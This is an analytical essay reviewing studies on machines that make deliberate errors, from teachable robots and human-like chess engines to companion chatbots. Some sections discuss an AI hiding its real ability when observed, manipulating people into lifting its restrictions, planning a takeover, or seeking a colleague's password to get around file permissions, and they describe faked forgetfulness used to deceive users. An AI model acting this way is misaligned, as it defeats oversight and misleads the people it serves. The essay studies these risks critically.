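A language model writes each reply from its instructions and the conversation so far. A developer can imitate forgetting by removing earlier messages from what the model receives, or can instruct the model to imitate a person who doesn't know something. The persona instructions used in the 2025 Turing tests had the models imitate someone with limited general knowledge, which may have helped them pass as human.

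Users are less likely to respond well when a chatbot forgets what they have said. Some of Zhou and Hu's participants complained that a chatbot couldn't follow the conversation, and suggested that it should remember what they had told it. Studies of robots found similar reactions, except when the robot joked about its mistake, as ERWIN did in its excuses for getting people's names wrong. When a chatbot used for work forgets something, the main effect is that the user has to explain it again.

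### A chatbot that failed and then explained itself

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested whether people would want to help a chatbot after it made mistakes. They had 244 people label 20 pictures with a chatbot, deciding, for example, whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested a label, the person chose one, and the pair succeeded only if both were right. The chatbot got the first 12 pictures right and the last eight wrong.

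The chatbot then apologised and, over four rounds of conversation, blamed its working conditions, including poor cooling, dust and long hours. Finally, it promised to do better. These explanations were false, since the researchers had planned the errors.

The researchers varied the chatbot's identity, emotional expression and use of emojis. It was called either Jamie or AI-Bot-002, with a matching picture. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or just stated the facts, and it either used emojis or didn't. Afterwards people rated their empathy for it and, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to help it, for instance by correcting a wrong label. The researchers also scored, from 1 to 9, how much people had comforted it during the conversation.

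Willingness to help averaged 4.11 when the chatbot expressed emotion and 3.76 when it didn't (p = 0.037). The name and the emojis made no significant difference. The effect of expressing emotion was small, accounting for under 2% of the variation between people, and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing three features.

The effects on comforting were clearer, and all three features increased it. Li and colleagues analysed these scores as logarithms. Converted back, a typical score was about 1.7 for the plainest chatbot and 4.4 for the one with all three features. Since scores up to 3 meant no comfort, even the most humanlike version usually got only mild sympathy. One person thought it seemed "cruel not to comfort it", another was annoyed with whoever was supposed to be cleaning its workspace, and a third pointed out that the chatbot wasn't alive.

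People who felt more empathy were also more willing to help, and in the researchers' statistical model, empathy accounted for the effect of emotional language. But the researchers measured empathy and willingness in the same survey, so they had to assume that empathy led to willingness and not the reverse.

The experiment is only partly relevant to the pratfall effect. It can't show whether failing made people like the chatbot more or less, because the researchers didn't measure liking and no group had a chatbot that got all 20 pictures right. It does support a pattern from the robot experiments, in which people's responses depend a good deal on what a machine says about its mistake.

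### Trading competence for charm

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, come closer to measuring what a less able chatbot would lose. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high warmth and low, medium or high competence, in all nine combinations. Each of 58 people had two exchanges with every combination, on a topic such as biology or relationship advice, and rated each combination on seven-point scales. Going from the lowest level to the highest changed the average ratings as follows:

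| | Higher competence | Higher warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Frustration | −2.16 | −0.74 |
| Human-likeness | Not significant | +1.31 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| Perceived warmth | +0.86 | +2.83 |

Competence mattered most for trust and usefulness, while warmth mattered most for human-likeness and closeness. Competence and warmth didn't interact significantly for trust, so their effects on it roughly add up. Going from high to low competence would lower trust in a chatbot by 2.31 points and going from low to high warmth would raise it by 0.60, so making both changes would reduce trust by about 1.7 points.

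A small drop in competence seems to do less harm. Going from high to medium competence lowered trust by only 0.34 points, while going from low to medium warmth raised it by 0.54. But the developer could make the chatbot warmer without making it less competent, and keep the trust gained from both. Lower competence also made the chatbot seem less warm and less close.

Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot was better at taking the user's perspective, but didn't change significantly when it seemed to share the user's feelings.

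Kadambi and colleagues write that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating. Their main tests give little support to the claim about seeming less human, because competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, alone or in combination with warmth. Warmth reduced frustration overall, and they report no significant interaction between warmth and competence for frustration.

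The study doesn't test the pratfall effect, because its chatbot was incompetent rather than capable with a single slip. The participants were also mostly young students who knew they were talking to an AI, and they reported their trust without having to act on it. Still, their ratings give developers little reason to make a chatbot less competent in order to make it likeable.

### From small robots to chatbots at work

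The favourable results for faulty robots probably don't carry over well to chatbots that people use every day. Part of the fun in the laboratory was physical comedy, such as a robot pointing the wrong way or failing to grip a picture, and people could see these mistakes at once. A chatbot's wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Users who don't notice the mistake won't find the chatbot more charming for it, and those who discover it later may already have acted on the answer.

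Chatbot errors are also more often what Brent Jones calls central, meaning that they involve the skill on display. A typo in a correct answer is a peripheral blunder, like the quiz contestant's spilled coffee. But a chatbot's main job is to produce good text and correct information, so most of its serious mistakes are failures at that job and could lead to algorithm aversion.

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Style* that charm can matter less than helping people complete a task. They asked people to find an embassy on a map with help from a friendly chatbot, a blunt one or a plain list of directions. People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the blunt one and did better with it, but those with the list did best. The friendly chatbot, which made no deliberate mistakes, also repeated directions when people seemed confused, so its advantage over the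 blunt one may not have come from its tone.

*Normality and the Turing Test* quotes an older version of this argument by Hayes and Ford, who wrote in 1995 that useful computer programs are often valuable "exactly by virtue of their lack of humanity". This is truer of spreadsheets than of companion chatbots, whose users may want someone to talk to more than correct answers. If humanlike flaws help anywhere, they probably help in companion chatbots.

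The findings about trust seem more likely to carry over between robots and chatbots than the findings about liking. Competence raised trust in Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot, and errors lowered trust in the robot arm that fetched cubes, even though the chatbot had no body and the arm couldn't talk.

However, the chatbot experiments are hardly closer to daily use than the robot ones. The Turing tests lasted five minutes, and the image-labelling experiment took about 20. A better test would give office workers the same chatbot for a few months. It would occasionally make and correct a typo for half of them, but its answers would be equally accurate for everyone. The researchers could track how much people liked it and how often they checked its work.

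## When an AI should perform below its best by design

Designers sometimes make a machine perform below its best so that people will like it, but this is probably the weakest reason to do so. They also do it to help children learn, give people a fair game, encourage people to help, and keep a powerful system under control. These reasons lead to very different machines. A person may ask a chess program to play like a beginner, but nobody wants an adviser to give wrong answers.

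### Errors for children to correct

In a study published in 2012, Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe put a NAO robot in an English class for Japanese children aged three to six. They called it a care-receiving robot because the children looked after it and taught it, whereas most classroom robots act as teachers. When it got an English verb wrong, the children could show it the right action.

The children learned verbs better when they taught them to the robot. To correct the robot's mistake, a child has to notice it, recall the right answer and demonstrate it. Teaching a verb also means practising it, so some of the gain may have come from repetition. But that hardly matters to a teacher, since the robot's mistake prompted the child to practise.

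The CoWriter project, which Deanna Hood, Séverin Lemaignan and Pierre Dillenbourg described in 2015, used the same idea for handwriting. A NAO robot "writes" a badly formed letter on a tablet, and the child writes a better one for it to copy. The software represents each letter as an average shape plus a set of adjustments, so it can deform a letter by making the adjustments too large. After each demonstration, it moves its adjustments closer to the child's. If it moved them halfway each time, three demonstrations would remove seven-eighths of the original error.

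In the researchers' first school studies, children aged six to eight improved a robot's writing until they were satisfied with it. This shows that the robot could learn from the children, but not that their own writing improved.

A later experiment by Shruti Chandra and colleagues (2018) did measure the children's learning. Over several weeks, some children taught a robot whose handwriting improved, and others taught one whose handwriting didn't. The children with the improving robot learned more. By the fourth week they also rated their robot's writing higher than the other children rated theirs, but they didn't find the robot any more likable or friendly.

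The errors therefore seem to help when they respond to teaching, and the benefit doesn't depend on the robot being more likable. The case for teachable robots thus largely doesn't rely on the pratfall effect. However, the experiment only compared two robots that made errors, so it can't show whether either taught handwriting better than an ordinary lesson.

### Opponents of human strength

Game designers have long built errors into games to make them playable. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes advice that Lars Liden gave video game programmers in 2003. He said computer-controlled enemies should move before firing, so that the player realises a fight has started, and their first shot should miss, so that the player learns where the attack is coming from. Liden also suggested giving enemies terrible aim so that players feel they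 are dodging bullets.

The strongest chess programs beat every human player, so developers usually weaken them by limiting how far ahead they search. Players have often complained that a weakened program doesn't play like a person. It may play brilliantly for ten moves and then give away a piece for no reason a human would recognise.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested whether weakened chess programs play like weaker people. It used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each limited to a different search depth, to predict the moves people had made in online games. If the weaker versions played like weaker people, they should have been best at predicting weaker players' moves. Instead, the stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level, including players they would easily have beaten. Leela, an open-source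 program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, predicted human moves better than Stockfish did, but no version of it matched a particular level of skill.

They then built Maia, which uses a neural network like Leela's but learns from human games. AlphaZero and Leela learn by playing against themselves and keep whatever helps them win. During training, Maia sees a position from a game between two people, along with the moves leading up to it, and gives each possible move a probability. The training then adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the move the person made, whether it was good or bad. The standard penalty for this kind of prediction is

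penalty = −ln(probability given to the move the person made)

The penalty would be 0.69 if the network gave that move a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave the move only 0.1. The higher penalty would change the network more.

Maia chooses its moves without searching ahead. A search would reveal the flaw in a tempting blunder and lead Maia to avoid it, but Maia is meant to make the mistakes a person would make.

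Maia has nine versions, each trained on games between people in one narrow band of ratings. The bands run from 1100 to 1900 on the chess site Lichess, where the average player is rated 1525. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested the versions on nine sets of about 500,000 positions. They left out each game's opening moves, which players often memorise, and any moves made with under 30 seconds left. Maia predicted the players' moves much more accurately than Stockfish or Leela, and each version was most accurate for players rated near those it had trained on.

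Later researchers have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) combines the separate models into one. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement in prediction from modelling the thinking behind a move, which Maia doesn't do explicitly.

Predicting a typical move is slightly different from playing like a typical person. Suppose that in each of 20 positions, 70% of players at a given level choose the same sound move and the rest blunder in various ways. A program that always picks the most popular move would make no blunders, while an average player would make about six. A designer who wants realistic mistakes could have the program choose moves at random, giving each move the same probability that a player would choose it.

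The chess experiments measured how well the programs predicted moves, so they don't show that people enjoy playing Maia more or learn more from it. But offering a weaker opponent doesn't require much evidence, because the player chooses the level and can change it. The errors are also part of what the player wants. Fun is what matters in a game, and people had more fun playing against Ragni and colleagues' robot when it made errors.

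### Robots that need help

Michio Okada, a roboticist at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, builds what he calls weak robots, which can't finish a job without someone's help. The best known is a rubbish bin on wheels with no arms. It wobbles up to a piece of litter and waits, and if someone drops the litter in, it bows. Another of his group's robots tells children folk tales but forgets important words, which the children can then supply.

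The rubbish bin can't pick anything up because its designers didn't give it an arm. The storyteller's forgetting, however, is a deliberate error, since a computer can easily store a folk tale. A child who discovered this might feel a little cheated, or might enjoy the game anyway, as children do when a parent pretends to forget the end of a familiar story.

Okada argues that helping benefits the helper. People who put litter in the bin have done something useful together with the robot, and a robot that did everything itself would leave them nothing to do. This is plausible for children, and perhaps for older people in care homes who have few chances to look after anyone, but less so for people in a busy office. Customers often helped the coffee robot, but probably because they wanted their coffee.

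A fair test would measure whether the helpers are better off, for instance whether the children remember the story or pick up more litter when the robot isn't there. Smiles and willingness to help aren't enough, because people who are glad to help once may soon tire of it.

### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy call an AI artificially stupid on a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a person's ability at that task. They suggest building human limits into artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because they fear that people could lose control of an AGI that greatly exceeds human ability.

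Some of the limits concern hardware. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the brain's storage at no more than 10¹⁵ bits, but would allow an AGI far less. They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then carry a copy of Wikipedia. Its working memory would hold only two or three items at a time. It would also decide more slowly when there was more to decide, following Hick's law from psychology:

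decision time = a + b × H

Here a and b are constants, and H is the uncertainty of the choice in bits. When all options are equally likely, H is 1 for two options, 2 for four and 3 for eight, so each doubling of the number of options adds the same delay.

Storage has since proved a poor measure of a language model's ability. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the 2025 Turing tests, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 80 times the proposed limit. A model with eight billion parameters at one byte each would fit under the limit but could still write passable essays and code much faster than any person.

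The other limits are cognitive biases. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 that might make an AGI safer. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, would stop it from successfully planning a takeover. Status quo bias would make it prefer to keep things as they are. The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others are watching them, would make it behave the same with little supervision as with a lot.

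The biases are the least convincing part of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal. The planning fallacy doesn't stop people from carrying out coups, so it may not stop an AGI. Several other biases would protect bad values as well as good ones. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect confirmation bias to make the AGI keep believing that it should help people, but the same bias would help it keep a mistaken belief that it shouldn't. They acknowledge that some of the biases could cause irrational behaviour and advise caution in using them.

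Limiting an AI to human abilities also doesn't guarantee safety. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI with human-level intelligence couldn't manipulate people into removing its restrictions, because it would lack superhuman persuasion. But ordinary con artists get people to hand over their passwords, and a program can make thousands of attempts at once.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. Their design assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. It may be impossible to build a generally intelligent machine under such tight limits. Preventing it from modifying itself may be difficult, and may conflict with keeping it open to correction. The approach also can't make a superintelligent machine safe. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) classifies the strategy as substrate-dependent, meaning it relies on matching the machine's hardware to the brain's. This is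 a serious constraint because today's AI systems already outperform most people at many tasks and run on hardware that has little in common with a brain.

An AI that performs badly on purpose can also be harder to monitor. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss the possibility that an AI might notice it was being observed and hide its real ability. If it has also been told to make human errors, a poor result could mean that the limits are working or that the AI is pretending. They suggest keeping records, which the AI can't erase, of which processes ran and how much computing power each one used. This would help, though a record of computing power doesn't show why the AI made a mistake.

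A limit on what an AI can access is easier to check than a limit on how well it reasons. An AI without access to a bank account can't empty the account, however capable it is, so nobody has to make it worse at arithmetic to protect the money.

### Failing a task openly

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 for the models it develops itself. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

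For example, someone might ask a model to update a file that it doesn't have permission to open. A model that aimed only to finish the task might look for a colleague's password. Under the draft code, the model should leave the file alone, even if it could easily find the password.

Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes several related rules. Models must stay within the limits that operators set, and must not expand their own goals or resist correction or shutdown. Any AI systems they delegate work to must operate under limits at least as strict and must also obey instructions to shut down. Users and operators cannot override certain refusals. For instance, a model may not help with a cyberattack, even if it has the skill.

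All of this makes a model less useful than it could be, but doesn't require it to make mistakes. The model's ability stays the same, and the person can see that the job isn't done and get someone else to do it. A deliberate error leaves the person believing the job is finished. It would also fit badly with the draft code, under which models should make their reasoning visible and not conceal what they do.

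The drawback is that some harmless tasks will fail because a rule is badly written. If the file's owner forgot to share it before going on holiday, a person in the office might reasonably find a way round the problem. There is no evidence yet on how often this will happen, because the September draft was not in use for training. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

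### Errors added only to charm

In a University of Lincoln press release about Biswas and Murray's first two robots, *Research reveals robot flaws are key to interacting with humans*, Allen (2015) wrote that people are less likely to form successful working relationships with robots that are too perfect. Biswas asked, "how can we interact with something that is more perfect than we are?"

People manage this every day with calculators and satnavs, but Biswas had companion robots in mind, including ones that support carers of older people and of children with autism. People may want more from a companion than from a calculator. However, nobody in the experiments behind the press release had to work with either robot or rely on it for care.

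Some of the suggested flaws could harm the people Allen mentions. A robot that forgets a name may amuse a student who visits a laboratory three times, but it may make someone with dementia wonder whether they gave the wrong name. A child who finds changes in routine distressing may also be upset by a robot that switches between acting happy and acting sad.

Designers can usually make a robot charming without deliberate errors, for example through the jokes and conversation that probably made ERWIN and MARC appealing. Deliberate errors are worth considering for charm only if they add something that friendliness and humour can't, and no experiment has yet shown that they do.

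### Admitting limits

A robot can also seem approachable by admitting a real limitation. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, using a wheeled robot that guides visitors around a building at the University of Sheffield. The robot could find its way but couldn't press the buttons in a lift, so it had to ask for help.

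The researchers made four versions of a 90-second video in which a visitor follows the robot to a laboratory. In one, the robot gave plain instructions, such as "Please press the down button". In another, it added remarks about its limits, such as "I cant quite reach the buttons" and, once in the lift, "good thing you're here to do that for me". In a third, it stated its intentions, explaining that the button would call the lift. The fourth included both the remarks about its limits and the statements of its intentions. Each of the 364 participants watched one video and rated the robot.

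The average ratings with and without the remarks about its limits were these:

| | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likability (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Ambiguity of the situation (1 to 7) | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| Willingness to use the robot (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 4.26 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The gain in likability (d = 0.77) was larger than the gain from eight errors in Salzburg on the same questionnaire, and the sample was eight times as big. Stating intentions had a smaller effect on likability (3.60 versus 3.40, d = 0.28) and no significant effect on willingness to use the robot.

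Neither kind of remark significantly changed people's trust in the robot. This is reassuring if trust should match a machine's reliability, because the robot found its way equally well in every video, and people didn't trust it less as a guide after it admitted that it couldn't reach a button.

But the remarks were friendly as well as honest. The robot that stated its limits also told the visitor "I am here as your tour guide", which doesn't mention a limit, and "good thing you're here" is close to a compliment. People probably liked this robot more partly because of its manners. A better comparison would include a robot that is just as chatty and grateful but doesn't mention its limits.

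The study also doesn't quite show what its title claims. Participants rated whether they would use the robot, including how much fun it would be, but none had to press a button for it. In Cameron and colleagues' statistical model, liking the robot, rather than the reduced ambiguity, explained the greater willingness to use it. Even so, reducing ambiguity may matter more in a real building, where a visitor who doesn't know what the robot needs could leave it outside the lift.

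Margaret Traeger and colleagues (2020) studied how a robot that voiced vulnerability affected the people around it. They formed 51 teams of three people and one robot, and each team played 30 rounds of a cooperative game on tablets. Depending on the team, the robot made a vulnerable statement, made a neutral one or stayed silent at the end of each round. The vulnerable statements included admissions of the robot's own mistakes, personal stories and jokes.

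People in the teams with the vulnerable robot talked to each other substantially more, shared the conversation somewhat more equally, and viewed their teams more positively. The robot seems to have made it easier for everyone to speak, perhaps because people worry less about looking foolish in front of a teammate that has just admitted a mistake.

The experiment varied what the robot said about itself, so it doesn't show that a team benefits from extra mistakes. It isn't a pure test of honesty either, since a robot has no past to tell personal stories about. A designer who wanted the same effect could have a robot admit the errors it already makes. A robot can also state its limits before a person relies on it, whereas it can apologize only after something goes wrong.

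### What a planted error costs

In an example with invented figures, an adviser chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, and its designer makes 1% of them wrong on purpose so that it seems less intimidating. If users notice seven of the ten deliberate errors each day, they miss three a day, or 1,095 a year.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a missed error costs. Say the extra charm is worth one cent per answer, or $10 a day, and each error that a user catches wastes 50 cents' worth of their time. If a missed error costs c dollars, the daily result is

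10 − (7 × 0.50) − 3c = 6.50 − 3c

The errors pay for themselves only if c is below about $2.17. Three kinds of advice give very different results:

| Advice | Cost of a missed error | Net result per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which film to watch | $0.10 | +$6.20 |
| When the last train leaves | $20 | −$53.50 |
| How much medicine to take | $5,000 | −$14,993.50 |

This would change little if users were more careful. If they noticed nine errors in ten, the train advice would still lose $14.50 a day. For the medicine advice to break even, they would have to catch about 9,999 errors in every 10,000. People usually ask for advice about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to catch nearly that many.

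The calculation also leaves out algorithm aversion. If the seven errors users caught each day led them to ignore just 1% of the 990 correct answers, they would lose about ten good answers a day, as many as the designer had spoiled.

The charm may be worth more than a cent an answer, and readers can substitute their own estimates. But its value is limited by how much people can like a chatbot, while a missed error can ruin whatever depends on the answer. Even in the film recommendations, the charm outweighs the harm only because a bad film does so little harm, and a joke about the adviser's own taste might be just as charming without wasting anyone's evening.

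### Conditions for a deliberate error

An AI should make deliberate errors only in things the person doesn't rely on it to get right, though these can still be part of its task. CoWriter's robot makes handwriting errors in a handwriting lesson, but the child relies on it to act as a pupil who needs correcting. The same errors would be a bad idea if the teacher also used the robot's letters as examples on the board.

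A deliberate mistake should be harmless even if nobody notices it, because some people won't. An AI can usually mispronounce a street name safely, but it shouldn't give the wrong one. When deciding whether a mistake is harmless, designers should consider the most vulnerable person likely to use the system.

A deliberate mistake should also be easy to undo, because designers can misjudge what is harmless. A chess player can start a new game, and a child can write the letter again. But the visitors in Salem and colleagues' study who poured orange juice into a plant pot could not undo it.

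People should know, at least in general terms, that the machine makes deliberate errors. Someone who picks Maia's 1100 level knows that it will play badly, and this doesn't spoil the game. For small children, telling their parents and teachers may have to be enough. But disclosure would make the adviser useless. If users knew that 1% of its answers were deliberately wrong but not which ones, they would have to check all 1,000 of its daily answers, which would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each.

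Finally, the error should benefit the person who has to deal with it, in a way that an accurate machine couldn't. A child learns by correcting the robot, and a chess player gets a game they might win. Longer conversations or better ratings mainly benefit the company that sells the machine. A companion robot might meet this standard if it makes a lonely person laugh by forgetting its own birthday, since the person loses nothing, but it probably wouldn't if it forgot the person's birthday.

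## How deliberate mistakes can be used to manipulate people

A company could build mistakes into a machine to make people like it, then use that liking to sell them things, keep them talking or get them to believe something they would otherwise check. This would be manipulation because it would influence people by getting around their judgement instead of giving them reasons. Nobody appears to have tested whether the whole strategy works, and the evidence for the separate steps is mixed.

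### From a slip to a sale

Imagine a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, that has a user's family details in its memory. One evening it calls the user's sister by the wrong name, apologises and says it's hopeless with names. A week later it recommends a paid upgrade. If the slip helps to sell the upgrade, it probably does so in four steps:

1. The slip makes the chatbot seem harmless or sincere.
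2. The user likes it more.
3. The user checks what it says less carefully.
4. The user puts up less resistance to a later request or claim.

The first step is mostly conjecture, and some evidence counts against it. Gompei and Umemuro's robot seemed less sincere when it made slips of the tongue, and Pepper's errors made Ayaz and colleagues' participants more suspicious. Researchers have tested the second step the most. The Salzburg experiment supports it, but several others don't.

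The closest evidence for the fourth step comes from the image-labelling chatbot, which people were more willing to help when it expressed sadness about its errors. But every version of the chatbot made errors, so the emotional language alone may have made people more willing to help.

Even if all four steps are real, the overall effect is probably small, because each step passes on only part of the effect before it. In the simplest model, the effects multiply:

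overall effect = (slip on liking) × (liking on checking) × (checking on compliance)

In the Salzburg study, errors raised liking for the robot by about 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose, using invented figures, that each standard deviation of extra liking reduced checking by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation less checking raised compliance by 0.3. Errors would then raise compliance by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 standard deviations, enough to increase the share of users who buy an upgrade from 10% to about 11%.

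Few users would notice a difference that small, but an app with a million users would sell almost 10,000 more upgrades. The company could also try different slips on different users and keep whichever led to the most sales, even if no one there knew why it worked.

### Friendly chatbots and wrong answers

Two experiments from 2026 compared warm chatbots with neutral ones to test whether a friendly manner makes people rely more on a chatbot. The first also included deliberately wrong answers, but it didn't test whether errors made the chatbot more likeable, so the two experiments are only indirect evidence about deliberate mistakes.

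In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, some people were told that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Half the chatbots were neutral. The others gave the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!" People could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

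The effects of warmth were these, in log-odds, where zero means no effect:

| | Effect of warmth | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | +0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | +0.66 | 0.057 |
| Finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.347 |
| Visiting a website that wasn't an AI tool | −0.59 | 0.502 |

An effect of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of accepting a wrong answer, so someone with a 30% chance of accepting one from the neutral chatbot would have about a 47% chance with the warm one. But the data are compatible with anything from almost no change in the odds to a fourfold increase. The effect was also one of several tested, and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

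Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth mattered when the chatbot was wrong. However, the estimated effect of warmth was nearly the same when the chatbot was right, so warmth may just make people a little more agreeable in general. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce accuracy. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

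Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked, which is the result most relevant to manipulation because the third step requires people to check less. Checking seemed to depend mainly on the person, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. If warmth did increase agreement, it probably affected how people chose between conflicting sources rather than whether they looked for any.

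The same three researchers ran a larger experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterward they made the decision and gave the rating again.

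All participants got the same counterarguments, but the assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't explain them with analogies from the person's work or hobbies. The neutral assistant without personalised analogies lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personalised analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive. Adding both made it about 3.6 points less persuasive, which was not a significant difference.

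Neither warmth nor personalisation detectably changed people's decisions. With each assistant, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant, so it can't show exactly how much of the change the assistants caused. But it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people to reject expert advice without being warm.

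Yazan and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the assistant. Those who trusted its competence more moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust moved less. People answered these questions after deciding, so the trust may not have caused the change. Still, planted mistakes could backfire on a manipulator, because a slip that makes a chatbot more likable could also make it seem less competent and therefore less persuasive. To avoid this, the slip would have to be peripheral, like a typo in a correct answer.

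### Misleading people about ability, humanity and friendship

Deliberate mistakes can mislead people about what a system can do, as when a chatbot with a perfect record of a conversation pretends to have forgotten it. They can also mislead people about whether they are talking to a human, as typing errors can in a Turing test. Finally, they can exploit people's attachment, even without any false statement. For instance, a companion that is open about being artificial could act endearingly helpless whenever someone is about to cancel their subscription.

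These wrongs can occur separately, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. A chatbot labelled as AI that fakes forgetfulness doesn't pretend to be human, and a scammer's chatbot that passes as human may not hide anything else about its abilities.

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three types of robotic deception. In external state deception, a robot misleads people about the world outside itself, as when a medical robot misleads them about their health to sell them unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, a robot seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals an ability or inner state that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that looks away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

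By this classification, a faked lapse of memory is hidden state deception, because the information is still stored. It could harm users as well as amuse them. Someone who thinks a chatbot has forgotten what they said about their marriage may speak more freely, while the company keeps a full transcript. If the chatbot then says it feels terrible about forgetting, that may also be superficial state deception.

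Danaher argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. We can't see into other people's minds, so we judge whether they care about us by how they behave. He thinks we should judge robots the same way. If a robot's affectionate behavior is consistent and reasonably complete, we have as good a reason as we could have to believe its affection is genuine. Critics such as Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, disagree. Turkle writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

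A deliberate mistake may count as deceptive even on Danaher's view, because he makes an exception for inconsistent behaviour. A chatbot that acts mortified by a mistake but makes the same one on a schedule with thousands of other people isn't behaving like someone who is sorry. Each user sees only their own conversation, though, so they can't discover the inconsistency.

Danaher considers hidden state deception much worse, and calls it betrayal when it damages a close relationship. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, with thick ones, such as friendship and family, which bring duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a company that markets a robot as a friend should not escape those duties by pointing out that it's a robot, though they wouldn't apply to a robot that only makes coffee.

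This argument requires robots to be capable of something like friendship, which many people will doubt. A simpler way to describe the wrong is that a company deceives its customer through a machine. Danaher himself recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and a companion app's signals may serve the company's.

People seem to make a similar distinction. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study that asked almost 500 people about three scenarios of robot deception. Participants accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's lie about its own capabilities. They usually blamed other parties, such as developers, for the lies they found unacceptable.

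### How many people have an AI companion

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had human friends too. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low.

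Survey respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI companions, the companions make them lonelier, or something else explains both. In any case, companion apps seem to attract people who may find it harder to leave.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day (p = 0.03) and spent more time with other people. This is a little evidence that using AI contributes to loneliness, but 84% of the participants said they mostly used it for productivity, so the result may not apply to AI companions. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) warns about dependency but acknowledges that some companions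 may help lonely people.

### Fiction, courtesy and consent

One defence of planted mistakes is that people enjoy illusions. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares the illusions that talking machines create to stage magic. People don't accuse a magician of fraud for seeming to saw an assistant in half. Similarly, someone might enjoy a forgetful chatbot as they would a forgetful character in a novel.

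This defence works well for an app that people use as fiction, but it is weaker for a companion app that makes more money the longer people stay. A magic show ends, whereas the app's maker has a reason to keep people using it. The audience at a magic show also knows it is being tricked. A companion app's users know they are talking to software, but they may think its forgetting is a real limit of the software and so not treat it as fiction.

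Another defence is that courtesy involves pretence. Danaher discusses an example from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell in which someone asks a friend's opinion of a poem and the friend replies, "you must have put a lot of work into it". Isaac and Bridewell think that robots will need some of this tact, and that deception can be acceptable when it serves a greater good.

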